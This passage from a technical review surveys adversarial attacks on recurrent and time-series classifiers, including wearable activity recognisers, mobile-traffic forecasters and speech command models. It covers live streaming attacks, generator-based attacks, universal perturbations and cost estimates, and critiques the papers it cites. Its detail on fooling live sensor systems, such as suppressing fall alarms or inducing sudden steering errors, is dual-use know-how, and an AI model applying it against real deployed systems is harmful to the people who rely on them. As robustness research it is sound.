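State-space models have a linear update, so the computer can combine steps 1 and 2 without knowing $h_0$, and at the same time combine steps 3 and 4, steps 5 and 6, and so on. It then combines the pairs into groups of four and the groups of four into groups of eight. After seven rounds it has covered 128 steps. This method is called a parallel scan, and Gonzalez traces it to a 1973 method by Stone for the ILLIAC IV, an early parallel computer.

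The trick fails for a tanh network because two tanh updates don't combine into a single one. The expression $\tanh(w\tanh(wh + a) + b)$ is no simpler than the two separate steps, and combining more steps only makes it longer. Gonzalez cites 1975 work by Hyafil and Kung showing that parallel processors speed up linear recurrences but not, in general, recurrences built from ratios of polynomials of degree above one.

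The backward pass, however, is always linear. Once the forward pass has fixed the states, the matrices $A_t$ are known, and the recursion $g_{t-1} = A_t^\top g_t$ only multiplies by them. In the three-step network from the worked example, the two factors are 0.8 × 0.9717 = 0.7774 and 0.8 × 0.9470 = 0.7576. The computer can multiply them first to get 0.5889, then multiply by the gradient at the last state, −0.7697. The result is −0.4533, the same as the step-by-step calculation.

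Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* that a parallel scan can compute the backward pass even if the forward pass ran sequentially. They derive the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and add that the input gradient, which an attacker needs, has a similar form. A parallel scan could therefore shorten the backward half of each PGD iteration on an ordinary recurrent network without any approximation.

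### Nonlinear recurrences in parallel

For the forward pass, Lim and colleagues use a form of Newton's method, which solves a nonlinear equation by solving a series of linear ones. They call it DEER. It starts with a guess for all the states at once, for example all zeros. Around that guess it replaces each nonlinear update by a straight-line approximation, and the approximations together form a linear recurrence:

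$$h_t^{\text{new}} = f(h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}, x_t) + A_t\,\big(h_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}\big).$$

A parallel scan solves this for every $t$, and the solution becomes the next guess. The procedure repeats until the states stop changing.

In the three-step network, the true states are 0.4621, 0.1681 and 0.2303.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
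| After one iteration | 0.4621 | 0.1579 | 0.2247 |
| After two iterations | 0.4621 | 0.1681 | 0.2303 |

The first state is exact after one iteration because it depends only on the known starting state. The second is exact after two, and so on, so the method always finishes within $T$ iterations, as Gonzalez states. But $T$ iterations would take longer than running the network step by step, so the method saves time only when the later states converge early, as the third one does here.

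According to *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024), each Newton iteration takes time proportional to $\log T$ if there are about as many processors as time steps. Gonzalez proves that the number of iterations grows only with $\log T$ if the network is stable, meaning that small differences between two runs shrink on average over time. If these differences grow, the method converges too slowly to be worthwhile.

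The product of state matrices determines both whether a perturbation fades or grows and whether an attacker can compute the states quickly. A network that amplifies small disturbances over many steps is easier to disturb with an early change, but parallel evaluation helps least on such a network.

### How much an attacker could gain

DEER gives the largest speed-ups when sequences are very long and states are very small. Lim and colleagues compared it with ordinary evaluation on a graphics processor, using an untrained GRU and batches of 16 sequences. With one unit and a million time steps, the forward pass took 15 milliseconds with DEER and 8.7 seconds with ordinary evaluation. Including the backward pass could raise the speed-up to more than 1,000 times, because the backward pass needs only one scan. With 64 units, however, the forward pass was only about 25% faster.

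The gain shrinks because a scan multiplies matrices by matrices, while the ordinary forward pass multiplies matrices by vectors. With $n$ units, the scan's time per step grows with $n^3$ and its memory with $n^2$. For the 16-unit accelerometer network, a simple scan needs roughly 100 times as many multiplications as stepping through the same linear recurrence in order. A graphics processor with idle cores may be able to handle the extra work, but a microcontroller certainly can't. The sequential chain is also fairly short, at only 128 readings per window.

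Danieli and colleagues avoid the large matrices by changing the network. In their versions of the GRU and LSTM, each unit's update depends on its own previous values but not on those of the other units, so most entries of the state matrix are zero. Three Newton iterations were enough in all their experiments, and evaluation was up to 665 times as fast as the simple sequential method. An attacker can't make this change to someone else's trained model without turning it into a different model. The attacker could use the fast version as a substitute and hope that its perturbations also fool the original, or attack a product that already uses such a cell.

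The attacker could also keep the original network and approximate only the matrices used in the Newton iterations. Gonzalez describes quasi-Newton methods that reduce the memory by a factor equal to the number of units. These methods don't change the final states if the iterations converge, so the attacker would still be differentiating the original network.

Lim and colleagues note that Newton's method needs fewer iterations when it starts from a good initial guess, and suggest using the solution from the previous training step. The same approach seems well suited to iterative attacks. Each PGD iteration moves each reading by at most the step size $\alpha$, so the network's states from one iteration should be a good initial guess for the next. Neither Lim and colleagues nor Danieli and colleagues test this, since their experiments are only about training and running networks.

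These methods could help someone evaluating a model on long recordings more than a live attacker. The scan and the Newton iterations both work on all the readings together, but on a stream the readings arrive one at a time. The attacker can update his own copy of the network as each reading arrives, so he has finished the first forward pass by the end of the window. FGSM then needs only the backward pass, which a scan could shorten, but by then the target network has processed every sample he wanted to change.

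## Attacks on a stream whose future is unknown

FGSM and PGD need the complete window, so an attacker targeting a live stream needs another way to choose each perturbation that doesn't require later readings.

### Observation against action

Gong and colleagues put this constraint into a formula. Let $d$ be the delay, in time steps, that comes from computing a perturbation and emitting it. The perturbation at step $t$ is then

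$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } t > d+1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the attacker looks for a function $g$ that changes the final label with as small a perturbation as possible.

Suppose an attacker on the 50 Hz accelerometer needs 50 milliseconds to compute and apply a perturbation. If he starts when sample 56 arrives, the first sample he can alter is sample 59, which arrives 60 milliseconds later. So $d = 2$, and the first three samples of the window go through unaltered.

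Gong and colleagues describe the attacker's choice as a trade-off between observation and action. As the window passes, the attacker sees more of the stream but has less of it left to alter. How much he loses by waiting depends on the network. In the one-unit network with $w = 0.9$, the effect of early readings fades, so he loses little by attacking late. The saturated unit with two stable resting states keeps the effect of an early switch between them, so an attacker who waits may miss his best opportunity.

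The unseen readings are partly predictable. For example, a person who has been walking for a second will probably take another step. An attacker can use such regularities to guess which perturbation will work.

A perturbation can be consistent across overlapping windows and still rely on readings that have not yet arrived. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes a single perturbation that changed the predicted class throughout windows 190 to 205 of a trace from beam-loss sensors at a particle accelerator. The perturbation was optimised over all these windows together, so the change to an early reading could depend on later ones.

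### Feedback from the current state

Deka and colleagues avoid predicting the future. Their attacker chooses a function $V$ of the hidden state that is large where the network favours a wrong label, and pushes the state in the direction that raises $V$ fastest at that moment:

$$\delta_t = \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(B_t^\top \nabla V(h)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the budget for each reading and $B_t$ is again the derivative of the new state with respect to the reading. The attacker needs only the current reading and the current state of the altered run. Each step differentiates one copy of the cell, so the time per reading is constant and the total time grows linearly with the length of the recording.

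In the three-step network from the worked example, the attacker wants to lower the final state and can choose $V = -h$. A higher reading always raises the state, so the rule lowers every reading by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this is the FGSM perturbation, and the label changes to "still".

The feedback rule does worse if we change the recurrent weight from 0.8 to −0.8. Lowering the second state now raises the third, so the attacker should raise the second reading and lower the other two. The rule still lowers all three, and the final state falls from 0.472 to 0.372. FGSM, which uses the whole window, lowers it to 0.194. Neither attack changes the label here, but the rule achieves only about a third of FGSM's reduction because it doesn't account for how later updates change the state.

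Deka and colleagues also give a slower variant, which they used for their activity-recognition experiment. It looks for a perturbation that satisfies

$$\delta = \alpha\, B(\delta)^\top e,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the altered and the clean state, and $B(\delta)$ is the average input derivative between the clean and the altered reading. The attacker guesses a value for $\delta$, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until it stops changing. He has to run two copies of the network, one on clean readings and one on altered ones. While the two states agree, $e$ is zero and so is $\delta$, so he needs some other small disturbance to get started. An approximation that tracks the solution from step to step was more than four times as fast in their tests.

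They trained a GRU with 50 units on smartphone recordings of the same six activities as in Kızılateş's system. The network had nine input channels derived from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and reached 93.41% accuracy. They drew 300 test windows at random and considered only windows that the network classified correctly. The next table gives the share of windows that the attack caused the network to mislabel, and the wrong label that was easiest to produce on purpose.

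| True activity | Any wrong label | Easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 88.71% | Upstairs, 54.84% |
| Upstairs | 84.61% | Walking, 46.15% |
| Downstairs | 86.11% | Upstairs, 86.11% |
| Sitting | 100% | Standing, 97.73% |
| Standing | 100% | Sitting, 100% |
| Lying | 20.97% | Sitting, 16.13% |

Even without an attack, the network mislabels 18.5% of sitting windows as "standing". It was difficult to make the network mislabel lying windows or label other activities "lying". The attack produced the label "lying" only from going upstairs, and then in only 5.77% of windows.

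In the example Deka and colleagues plot, each change stays below 0.15. They perturbed all nine channels, but a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope supply only six independent readings. The other three channels must come from processing, so an attacker who controls the sensors could not set all nine freely. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can write directly to the network's input.

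They did not compare these results with PGD on the same windows. Their comparison with an attacker who knows the whole signal uses one sine wave and a GRU with two units. With changes limited to 0.15, both the feedback rule and an optimal-control method made the GRU give the wrong label with over 94% confidence. Since both succeeded, the example doesn't show how much smaller a perturbation an attacker who knew the future could have used.

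### Planning against a predicted future

An attacker who plans one step ahead would avoid the mistake in the network with the negative weight. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, built such an attack for networks that give an output at every step. They call it the Predictive Attack. At time $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon}\; \ell_t + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+M} \mathbb{E}\,[\ell_i],$$

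where $\ell_i$ measures how far the output at step $i$ is from the one he wants, and $M$ is the number of steps he looks ahead. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over possible future readings, which a second recurrent network generates from the readings so far. He trains this predictor in advance on examples of the stream.

When reading $x_t$ arrives, the attacker predicts the next $M$ readings and jointly optimizes the perturbations for all $M + 1$ readings, using up to 100 iterations of PGD. He applies only the first perturbation. When the next reading arrives, he replaces his prediction of it with the true value, updates his copy of the hidden state, and repeats the prediction and optimization.

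Replanning at every reading takes a lot of computation. With $M = 10$ and 100 iterations, each reading takes 2 × 11 × 100 = 2,200 sequential cell steps, excluding the predictor. A 128-sample window takes about 280,000 steps, 11 times as many as PGD on the stored window.

Joe and colleagues compare the Predictive Attack with three others. The Greedy Attack minimises only the current term $\ell_t$. The Clairvoyant Attack uses the true future readings, which no live attacker has. The IID Attack replaces the predicted readings with random draws from past data, so the attacker doesn't need a predictor.

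Random readings can serve as a forecast when the network's own dynamics largely determine the best direction for the perturbation, because a wrong guess about the next reading then does little harm to the attack. In the network with the recurrent weight of −0.8, for example, raising the second reading lowers the third state whatever the third reading turns out to be, so the best direction follows from the weight.

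Joe and colleagues tested the attacks on six datasets. Two consist of images that the network reads column by column. The others are hospital records for predicting death, walking accelerations for identifying which of 22 people is walking, camera frames for steering a car, and weather readings for predicting a building's electricity use. The target networks were LSTMs, with a convolutional front end for the camera images. The attacker tried to make the network output a chosen sequence of labels or values that changed over time. For classification, the score was the share of time steps at which the network output the chosen label.

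At the largest budget for each dataset, the Predictive Attack averaged 98% of the Clairvoyant Attack's score and 138% of the Greedy Attack's. The IID Attack reached 93% of the Predictive Attack's score. A score close to the Clairvoyant Attack's can still be low. On the walking data, with readings scaled to between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, the Predictive Attack produced the intended label at only 54% of time steps, even though that budget is half the full range. The gaps between attacks may also be larger at smaller budgets, and the Clairvoyant score is only the best that PGD found.

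Joe and colleagues also made the predictions worse by mixing in 40% random noise.

| Data | Predictive Attack | With noisy predictions | Greedy Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Clothing images | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Hospital records | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Walking accelerations | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Joe and colleagues conclude that even with poor predictions, the attack still beats the Greedy Attack. That holds for the first three datasets but not for the accelerometer data, where the attack did worse with bad predictions than with none. The score rose with the lookahead $M$ up to a point and then fell, which they attribute to errors in the more distant predictions.

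They measured how long the attack needed per reading to reach 90% of its full performance. It took 0.03 seconds on the hospital records, which arrive hourly, and 0.05 seconds on the weather readings, which arrive every ten minutes. On the camera images it took 0.25 seconds, which is too slow because a new frame arrives about every 0.03 seconds. They suggest dedicated hardware or a smaller predictor to speed it up. They give no time for the accelerometer data. If an attack on Kızılateş's network also took 30 milliseconds per reading, it would miss the 20-millisecond deadline, but his network is small and might allow a faster attack.

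The attacker can also plan when errors appear. A perturbation that prepares the hidden state for a later error often changes earlier outputs too. To prevent this, Joe and colleagues penalized wrong outputs outside the last quarter of the sequence, which mostly confined the errors to that quarter. For steering, they rewarded a large gap between the worst error and the average error. At the largest budget, this about doubled the gap compared with the ordinary objective, so the car would swerve suddenly instead of drifting.

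### Imitating a slow attack

Gong and colleagues do the optimisation before the attack. They first run a slow attack on many complete recordings and store each recording with its perturbation. They then train a network to predict that perturbation from only the beginning of the recording. During the live attack, this network replaces the optimisation, so each decision takes one forward pass.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network that recognised ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about recurrent networks. Each recording lasted one second, and the attacker could choose when to add five 0.01-second bursts of noise. They limited the duration of the noise but not its loudness, because a quiet perturbation might be lost between the loudspeaker and the microphone.

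The slow attack was a random search called differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate timings and combines the best ones. With 10 candidates and 75 rounds, it queried the target about 750 times per recording. It used the target's confidence scores but no gradients. The imitating network combined convolutional layers with three LSTM layers. Every 0.01 seconds, it updated its estimate of the five best times for a burst and emitted one if it was due. The delay was also 0.01 seconds, or 160 audio samples.

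At the loudest setting, the live attack changed the label in 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the slow attack on complete recordings. At most other settings, its success rate was 30% to 50% of the slow attack's, and it did clearly better than random noise. On recordings that were not used to train either the target or the imitating network, its success rate reached 42.2%.

Most of this loss seems to come from the imitation rather than the unknown future. On average, the live bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the times the slow search had chosen. Even with the whole recording, the imitating network's estimates were still 0.1091 seconds off. However, the slow search is an uncertain standard because it gives different results when repeated on the same recording, and a burst at a different time might work equally well.

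In one recording that Gong and colleagues traced, the estimates settled only after half the speech had passed, and by then the network had emitted three of its five bursts.

Joe and colleagues reimplemented the imitation attack and compared it with the Predictive Attack on four of their datasets. Both attacks tried to make the last output wrong, and the imitation attack was trained to imitate the Clairvoyant Attack. The Predictive Attack reached 88% to 100% of the Clairvoyant Attack's success, and the imitation attack reached 24% to 94%. The targets were recurrent networks, but the comparison depends on how well Joe and colleagues adapted a method designed for placing bursts of sound. They also note that the imitation attack is faster, since the Predictive Attack has to run PGD for every reading.

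### Splitting the work between offline and online phases

*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) keeps the online optimisation but prepares a better starting point for it. The attacker has limited time to compute offline, before the input arrives, and online, after it arrives. An attacker with no offline time runs an ordinary attack such as PGD, while one with no online time has to use a perturbation prepared in advance for any input.

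The offline phase takes several images of one class, computes a perturbation for each that makes the model assign it to the same wrong class, and measures how strongly these perturbations correlate. It keeps the one that correlates best with the others. The online phase starts PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack from this perturbation and stops when the time runs out.

On handwritten digits, starting from the prepared pattern made PGD much more effective when it ran for few iterations. After 10 iterations, the target classified 84.9% of images correctly when the attack started from zero, 47% when it started from random noise and 13.7% when it started from the prepared pattern. After 40 iterations, accuracy was below 2% for all three starting points.

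The evidence is less clear for small colour photographs. Guesmi and colleagues report that ROOM reached 60% success at 200 images per second, while ordinary PGD ran at only 1.4 images per second. But in their test by number of iterations, PGD starting from zero reduced accuracy to 19% after three iterations and 9.56% after four, while ROOM reduced it to 13.1% after three. By that measure, the prepared pattern saved less than one iteration, which can't explain a more than 100-fold difference in speed.

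ROOM was tested only on convolutional image classifiers, and its online phase needs the complete input. It therefore helps an attacker meet a deadline but doesn't help with readings that haven't arrived yet. A fixed pattern may also work less well on windows of walking data, because they start at different points in the stride and the attacker might need to shift the pattern to match.

### Attacks on forecasters

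Two other studies attack forecasting models as the data arrive. *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, by Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, studies a convolutional network that decides how much capacity a mobile network should reserve. The attacker forecasts the next traffic value and then queries the model three times, with the current value unchanged, raised by $\varepsilon$ and lowered by $\varepsilon$. The attacker then chooses the option that would cost the operator most if the attacker's forecast is right.

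Each value in the traffic data is a total over ten minutes or an hour, so the attacker has time to estimate the current total and change it before the interval ends. He can add traffic from his own devices or disconnect some that normally transmit.

On data from Milan, changes of 10% of peak traffic raised the operator's average cost from 0.13 to 0.31, or 2.4 times its normal level. An attacker who knew the true next value could raise it to 3.1 times normal. Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's forecaster by adding unbiased noise to the true future values, rather than building one. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit for forecasts with the same average error. Forecasts with four times the squared error still did more damage than changes in a random direction. The attacker chooses among only three options, so a rough forecast is often enough.

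In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) study when an attacker should act if he wants to alter fewer than 10% of time steps. They attack a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead. For each forecast, the attacker computes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. He applies a gradient attack such as FGSM only when this interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones.

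On the attacked steps, the forecast error was 1.08 to 2.42 times as large as under an attack that did not select steps this way. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the chosen steps, which have wide intervals, as those where the model is most confident, but a wide interval normally means low confidence. They themselves say that intervals widen when demand is volatile. The forecaster would probably make larger errors at such times anyway, so the comparison may overstate how much the timing contributes.

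### How the methods compare

The table lists what each attack on streaming data requires, how much computation it uses per time step, and how its results compare with those of an attacker who knows the future of the stream.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Work per time step | Result relative to full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback rule (Deka and colleagues) | Weights, current state and reading | Derivative of one cell | Both succeed on one sine wave |
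| Predictive Attack (Joe and colleagues) | Weights, current state and reading, trained predictor | PGD over several steps; 0.03 to 0.25 s | 98% |
| IID Attack (Joe and colleagues) | Weights, current state and reading, past data | PGD over several steps | About 91% |
| Imitation (Gong and colleagues) | Target's scores during preparation | One forward pass every 0.01 s | 48% at the loudest setting |
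| Three queries (Miermont and colleagues) | Target's outputs, traffic forecast | One forecast and three queries | About two-thirds of the added cost |

The percentages come from different targets, budgets and measures of success, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. The 91% combines two averages, 98% and 93%. The direct test by Joe and colleagues is a better basis for choosing between planning and imitation, and it supports planning if there is enough time between readings.

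The near-clairvoyant results also depend on the attacker seeing $x_t$ before altering it. Hacked firmware can do this if it holds each reading back until the perturbation is ready. An attacker who shakes the device must rely on the previous reading, however fast the computation, because the sensor measures the shaking and the wearer's movement together.

The Predictive Attack offers a possible way to handle a delay, since each plan includes perturbations for the next $M$ readings. A delayed attacker could use a later perturbation instead of the first, but would have to predict the readings in between, and errors in those predictions would also produce the wrong hidden state. On the walking data, where the Predictive Attack with noisy predictions already did worse than the Greedy Attack, even a short delay could remove the benefit of planning.

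## Attacks that need no model gradient once they run

An attacker can shorten the delay by doing the slow computation before the stream starts. He can train a network to produce perturbations, prepare a single perturbation to use on every input, or attack a model that takes less compute than the target. In each case he computes the gradients or makes the queries beforehand and reuses the result many times.

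*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) notes that FGSM is fast enough to generate adversarial time series in real time. An attack is therefore worth preparing in advance mainly if it is nearly as strong as an iterative attack.

### A generator trained through a frozen target

GENADA, the attack by Baronov and colleagues, trains a generator network $G$ that reads a whole series $x$ and outputs one number for each reading. During training the perturbation is

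$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)).$$

Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no reading changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The training program adds $\delta$ to the series, runs the target on the result and computes the loss for the wrong label. It then adjusts the generator to reduce this loss while keeping the target's weights fixed. The gradient passes back through the target to the altered readings, as in FGSM, and from there into the generator. All the tests used two-class problems, which have only one wrong label.

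After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every reading changes by the full budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a generator output of 0.1 changes a reading by 0.03 in training but by 0.3 in the attack. The generator was not trained with perturbations this coarse.

An iterative version applies the generator $T$ times. Each step adds a perturbation of at most $\varepsilon/T$, and the next step takes the altered series as input. Differentiating through all the steps would take a lot of memory, so training computes gradients only for the last three. Training begins with a three-step attack and adds a step after each epoch (one pass through the training data) until it reaches $T$ steps, usually 5 or 15.

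The generator does not have to be recurrent, even if the target is. The most reliable generator in the tests was PatchTST, a transformer, so the attack no longer has to process the time steps in order. It still needs the complete series before it can start, which is too late on a live stream unless the attacker trains it to work from earlier readings.

Baronov and colleagues also offer a proof that the generator comes close to the best possible perturbation. If the generator misses that perturbation by at most $\eta$, they claim, the loss falls short by at most $C\eta^2/2$, plus a term for incomplete training, where $C$ bounds how fast the loss gradient changes. The proof uses an upper bound on the generator's loss where it needs a lower one. For example, suppose the loss is $2\delta$ and the perturbation $\delta$ can be at most 0.3. The best perturbation is then 0.3, and a generator that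 outputs 0.25 has a loss 0.1 below the best. The loss is linear, so $C$ is 0 and the formula allows no shortfall.

### How black-box is GENADA?

Baronov and colleagues define their setting as black-box, with no access to the model or its weights, but this description fits only after training. They later acknowledge that the main training procedure requires white-box access, because every training step backpropagates through the target.

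They also propose a version that uses the target's gradients only once. It runs iterative FGSM on each training series, stores the perturbations $\delta^{\text{stored}}$, and trains the generator to reproduce them by minimising

$$\|\delta^{G}(x) - \delta^{\text{stored}}(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\, \|\delta^{G}(x)\|_2^2.$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, favours small perturbations. This procedure, called distillation, keeps tanh during the attack because the stored perturbations include intermediate sizes. For example, if ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ move a reading up six times and down four times, the total change is $0.2\varepsilon$, which a sign function can't reproduce.

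Computing the stored perturbations still takes gradients. Baronov and colleagues suggest that a black-box attack could produce the perturbations instead, but report no results for this. They describe the stored attack's fooling rate as a hard upper limit for a perfectly distilled generator, yet one type of generator exceeded it on two targets. An imperfect copy can exceed the limit because its errors sometimes help the attack.

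They also report that generators work well when their architecture differs from the target's, and take this as support for black-box use. But a transformer generator trained with an LSTM's gradients is still a white-box attack on that LSTM. A black-box test would need a target whose gradients were not used to train the generator.

### When training pays for itself

Baronov and colleagues report that GENADA generates perturbations faster than both FGSM and iterative FGSM. They support this with a plot of time against effectiveness but give no numerical run times.

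We can still estimate when the training pays. Count the work in gradients of the target, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. Assume that the generator is as large as the target and that a backward pass costs as much as a forward pass. Each training example then costs about two gradients, because the computation runs forward and backward through both networks. With $n$ training series and $E$ epochs, training costs $2nE$. Afterwards the generator needs one forward pass per series, or half a gradient, while an iterative attack needs $K$ gradients. Training pays for itself after

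$$N = \frac{2nE}{K - \tfrac12}$$

series. The next table applies this to the three datasets in the paper. Baronov and colleagues trained for up to 200 epochs but found that the attacks typically stopped improving after 10 to 100, so the table includes a short run as well.

| Dataset | Training series | Test series | Break-even against 10-step iterative FGSM, 200 epochs | Same, 10 epochs | Break-even against FGSM, 200 epochs |
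|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 50 | 150 | 2,100 | 105 | 40,000 |
| PowerCons | 180 | 180 | 7,600 | 380 | 144,000 |
| Strawberry | 613 | 370 | 25,800 | 1,290 | 490,000 |

By this count, ten epochs on GunPoint is the only case where training uses less computation than it saves on the test set. The accelerometer produces a new window every 1.28 seconds, so 25,800 windows cover about nine hours of signal. The iterative version saves less computation, since its fifteen steps take the equivalent of about 7.5 gradients per series, compared with 10 for iterative FGSM.

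These figures measure total computation, and a graphics processor can train on many series at once. They matter most to a researcher who wants to test a model with little computation. A live attacker with a deadline may accept any amount of training beforehand if it makes the attack fast enough.

### TSFool: searching with an automaton

TSFool, by Wang and colleagues, starts from the network's own mistakes. It looks for a misclassified series that nevertheless resembles its true class, then moves a correctly classified neighbour towards it. To find such series, it imitates the network with a weighted finite automaton, a model with a limited number of states and a table of probabilities for moving between them. The construction has four steps:

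1. Divide the range of readings into narrow intervals, each about a tenth as wide as the average change from one reading to the next. If successive accelerometer readings differ by 0.05 g on average, an interval is 0.005 g wide.
2. Run the network on the test series and apply its readout to the hidden state after every reading. Hidden states that give the same leading classes with similar confidence become a single automaton state.
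3. For each interval, count how often the network moved from one automaton state to another when a reading fell in that interval, and convert the counts to probabilities.
4. For each automaton state, record how the network's outputs are distributed over the classes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three automaton states, two classes and a series of three readings. The readings fall in intervals with the transition matrices

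$$E_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & 0 & \tfrac34 \\ 0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad
E_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \\ 1&0&0 \\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad
E_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0 \\ 0&\tfrac14&\tfrac34 \\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&\tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The automaton starts in its first state with certainty, which we write as $(1, 0, 0)$. Multiplying by one matrix per reading gives

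$$(1,0,0) \to \left(\tfrac14, 0, \tfrac34\right) \to \left(\tfrac{7}{16}, \tfrac{7}{16}, \tfrac18\right) \to \left(\tfrac{1}{32}, \tfrac{39}{64}, \tfrac{23}{64}\right).$$

The three states assign probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 3/4 to the first class. Its total is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{32}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{39}{64}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{23}{64}\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac{73}{256},$$

and the second class gets the remaining 183/256, or about 71%. If the second class is correct and the network chose the first, this series is a candidate for the attack.

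The automaton can be right where the network is wrong because it discards most of the detail in the hidden state and outputs what usually happens after similar readings. Wang and colleagues compare this to how a person would judge the series, but the comparison is loose because the automaton learns only from the network's behaviour. The automaton's data can also have gaps. Two rows of $E_1$ contain only zeros, so if a new series reached the state for one of those rows before a reading in that interval, that state's share of the probability would disappear.

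For each candidate, TSFool picks the closest correctly classified series of the same class and runs the network on evenly spaced points along the line between them. It finds two neighbouring points that the network labels differently and repeats the search between them. If each round divides its segment into ten parts, three rounds locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original line's length.

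The last step adds a tiny perturbation in the same direction but sets it to zero at randomly chosen time steps. Different random choices produce a batch of altered series from one search. Some may keep the correct label because the perturbation skips a reading that mattered.

### When TSFool needs hidden states

The search along the line uses only labels, but building the automaton requires class scores after every reading. An attacker can read these scores directly if the network outputs them at every step. Otherwise, if the network accepts series of any length, the attacker can submit the first reading, then the first two, and so on, which takes 128 queries for a 128-sample window.

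Many products accept only complete windows and return one result. To attack such a product, the attacker has to read the hidden states and apply the readout himself. This requires access to the model's internals, which is why Wang and colleagues call the method "gray-box". Attackers can easily get this access on Kızılateş's accelerometer system because the weights are public.

### An attack that chooses its own targets

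TSFool's average success rate was 87.76%, compared with 83.53% for JSMA, the best benchmark. However, TSFool attacks only the neighbours of suitable misclassified series, while the benchmark attacks had to alter every test series. Wang and colleagues checked the effect of this difference in two ways.

On TSFool's chosen targets, the success rate of FGSM rose from 72.12% to 83.94%, and Auto-Attack became the best benchmark with 84.29%. Extending TSFool to all test series, by pairing each one with the nearest suitable misclassified series, lowered its success rate to 83.93%, only 0.4 points above JSMA. It also more than doubled the average size of TSFool's changes, from 4.63% to 10.71% of the data's range. TSFool still had the best Camouflage Coefficient of all the attacks, but most of its lead in success rate came from the choice of targets.

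The number of independent trials is also small. TSFool's perfect score on GunPoint comes from 80 altered series. If each search produced 20 copies, as the totals suggest, there were only four searches on GunPoint and one on the two-channel heart recordings.

TSFool starts from series that the network misclassifies, so it would not work on a network that made no mistakes. Wang and colleagues reply that these series can come from any real-world data, but the attacker would still need the true labels to recognise the mistakes.

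### Transformation networks

*Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* describes an earlier kind of generator, the adversarial transformation network, which Baluja and Fischer introduced for images. Its training loss is the sum of a penalty for changing the series and a term that pushes the target class's score above all the others. Unlike GENADA's generator, it takes both the series and a gradient with respect to the series as input, so the attack still needs one backward pass each time it runs.

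That gradient can come from a student, a small convolutional network that imitates the target. An attacker on a slow recurrent target would then avoid backpropagation through time. The experiments did not test a recurrent target, only a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Attacks that used the convolutional target's own gradients found significantly more adversarial series than attacks through a student.

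The results also depended on the target class. On one dataset, three of the four attacks found no adversarial series when targeting the first class, but found 9, 3 and 1 when targeting the second. The paper argues that the trained generator and student could run on small portable devices, but gives no run times.

### One perturbation for every window

The cheapest attack adds the same perturbation to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small perturbation can make an image classifier mislabel most natural images, and that it also works well on other networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains how to build one. The attacker starts with a perturbation $v$, adds it to an example $x_i$, and runs an ordinary attack such as FGSM to find a further change $\Delta v_i$.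 He then updates

$$v \leftarrow \Pi(v + \Delta v_i),$$

where $\Pi$ keeps $v$ within the budget, and goes on to the next example.

Once $v$ is computed, attacking a sensor stream takes one addition per reading and requires no knowledge of future readings. If windows overlap, $v$ must also change each reading by the same amount in every window that contains it. When a new 128-sample window starts every 64 samples, a perturbation that repeats every 64 samples meets this requirement. The attacker also has to know when windows start, or compute a $v$ that works for any starting point.

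A universal perturbation can fail against a linear classifier with two classes because adding $v$ shifts the score of every window by the same amount. A shift that turns "walking" into "standing" also moves the "standing" windows further from the decision boundary. An attacker therefore could not make all the labels wrong, though the shift would be enough if he only wanted to suppress fall alarms.

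### Perturbations borrowed from another model

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested how often perturbations computed for one activity-recognition system also fool, or transfer to, another. They varied the model, the wearer, the position of the sensor on the body and the dataset. Perturbations transferred well in most cases when any wrong label counted as success. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% and fell sharply as the two systems' data became less alike.

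These attacks work less well on recurrent targets. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a substitute model on the target's predictions for gesture recordings and aimed for particular wrong labels. They succeeded on 33.0% of test series against a convolutional network and 6.8% against an LSTM.

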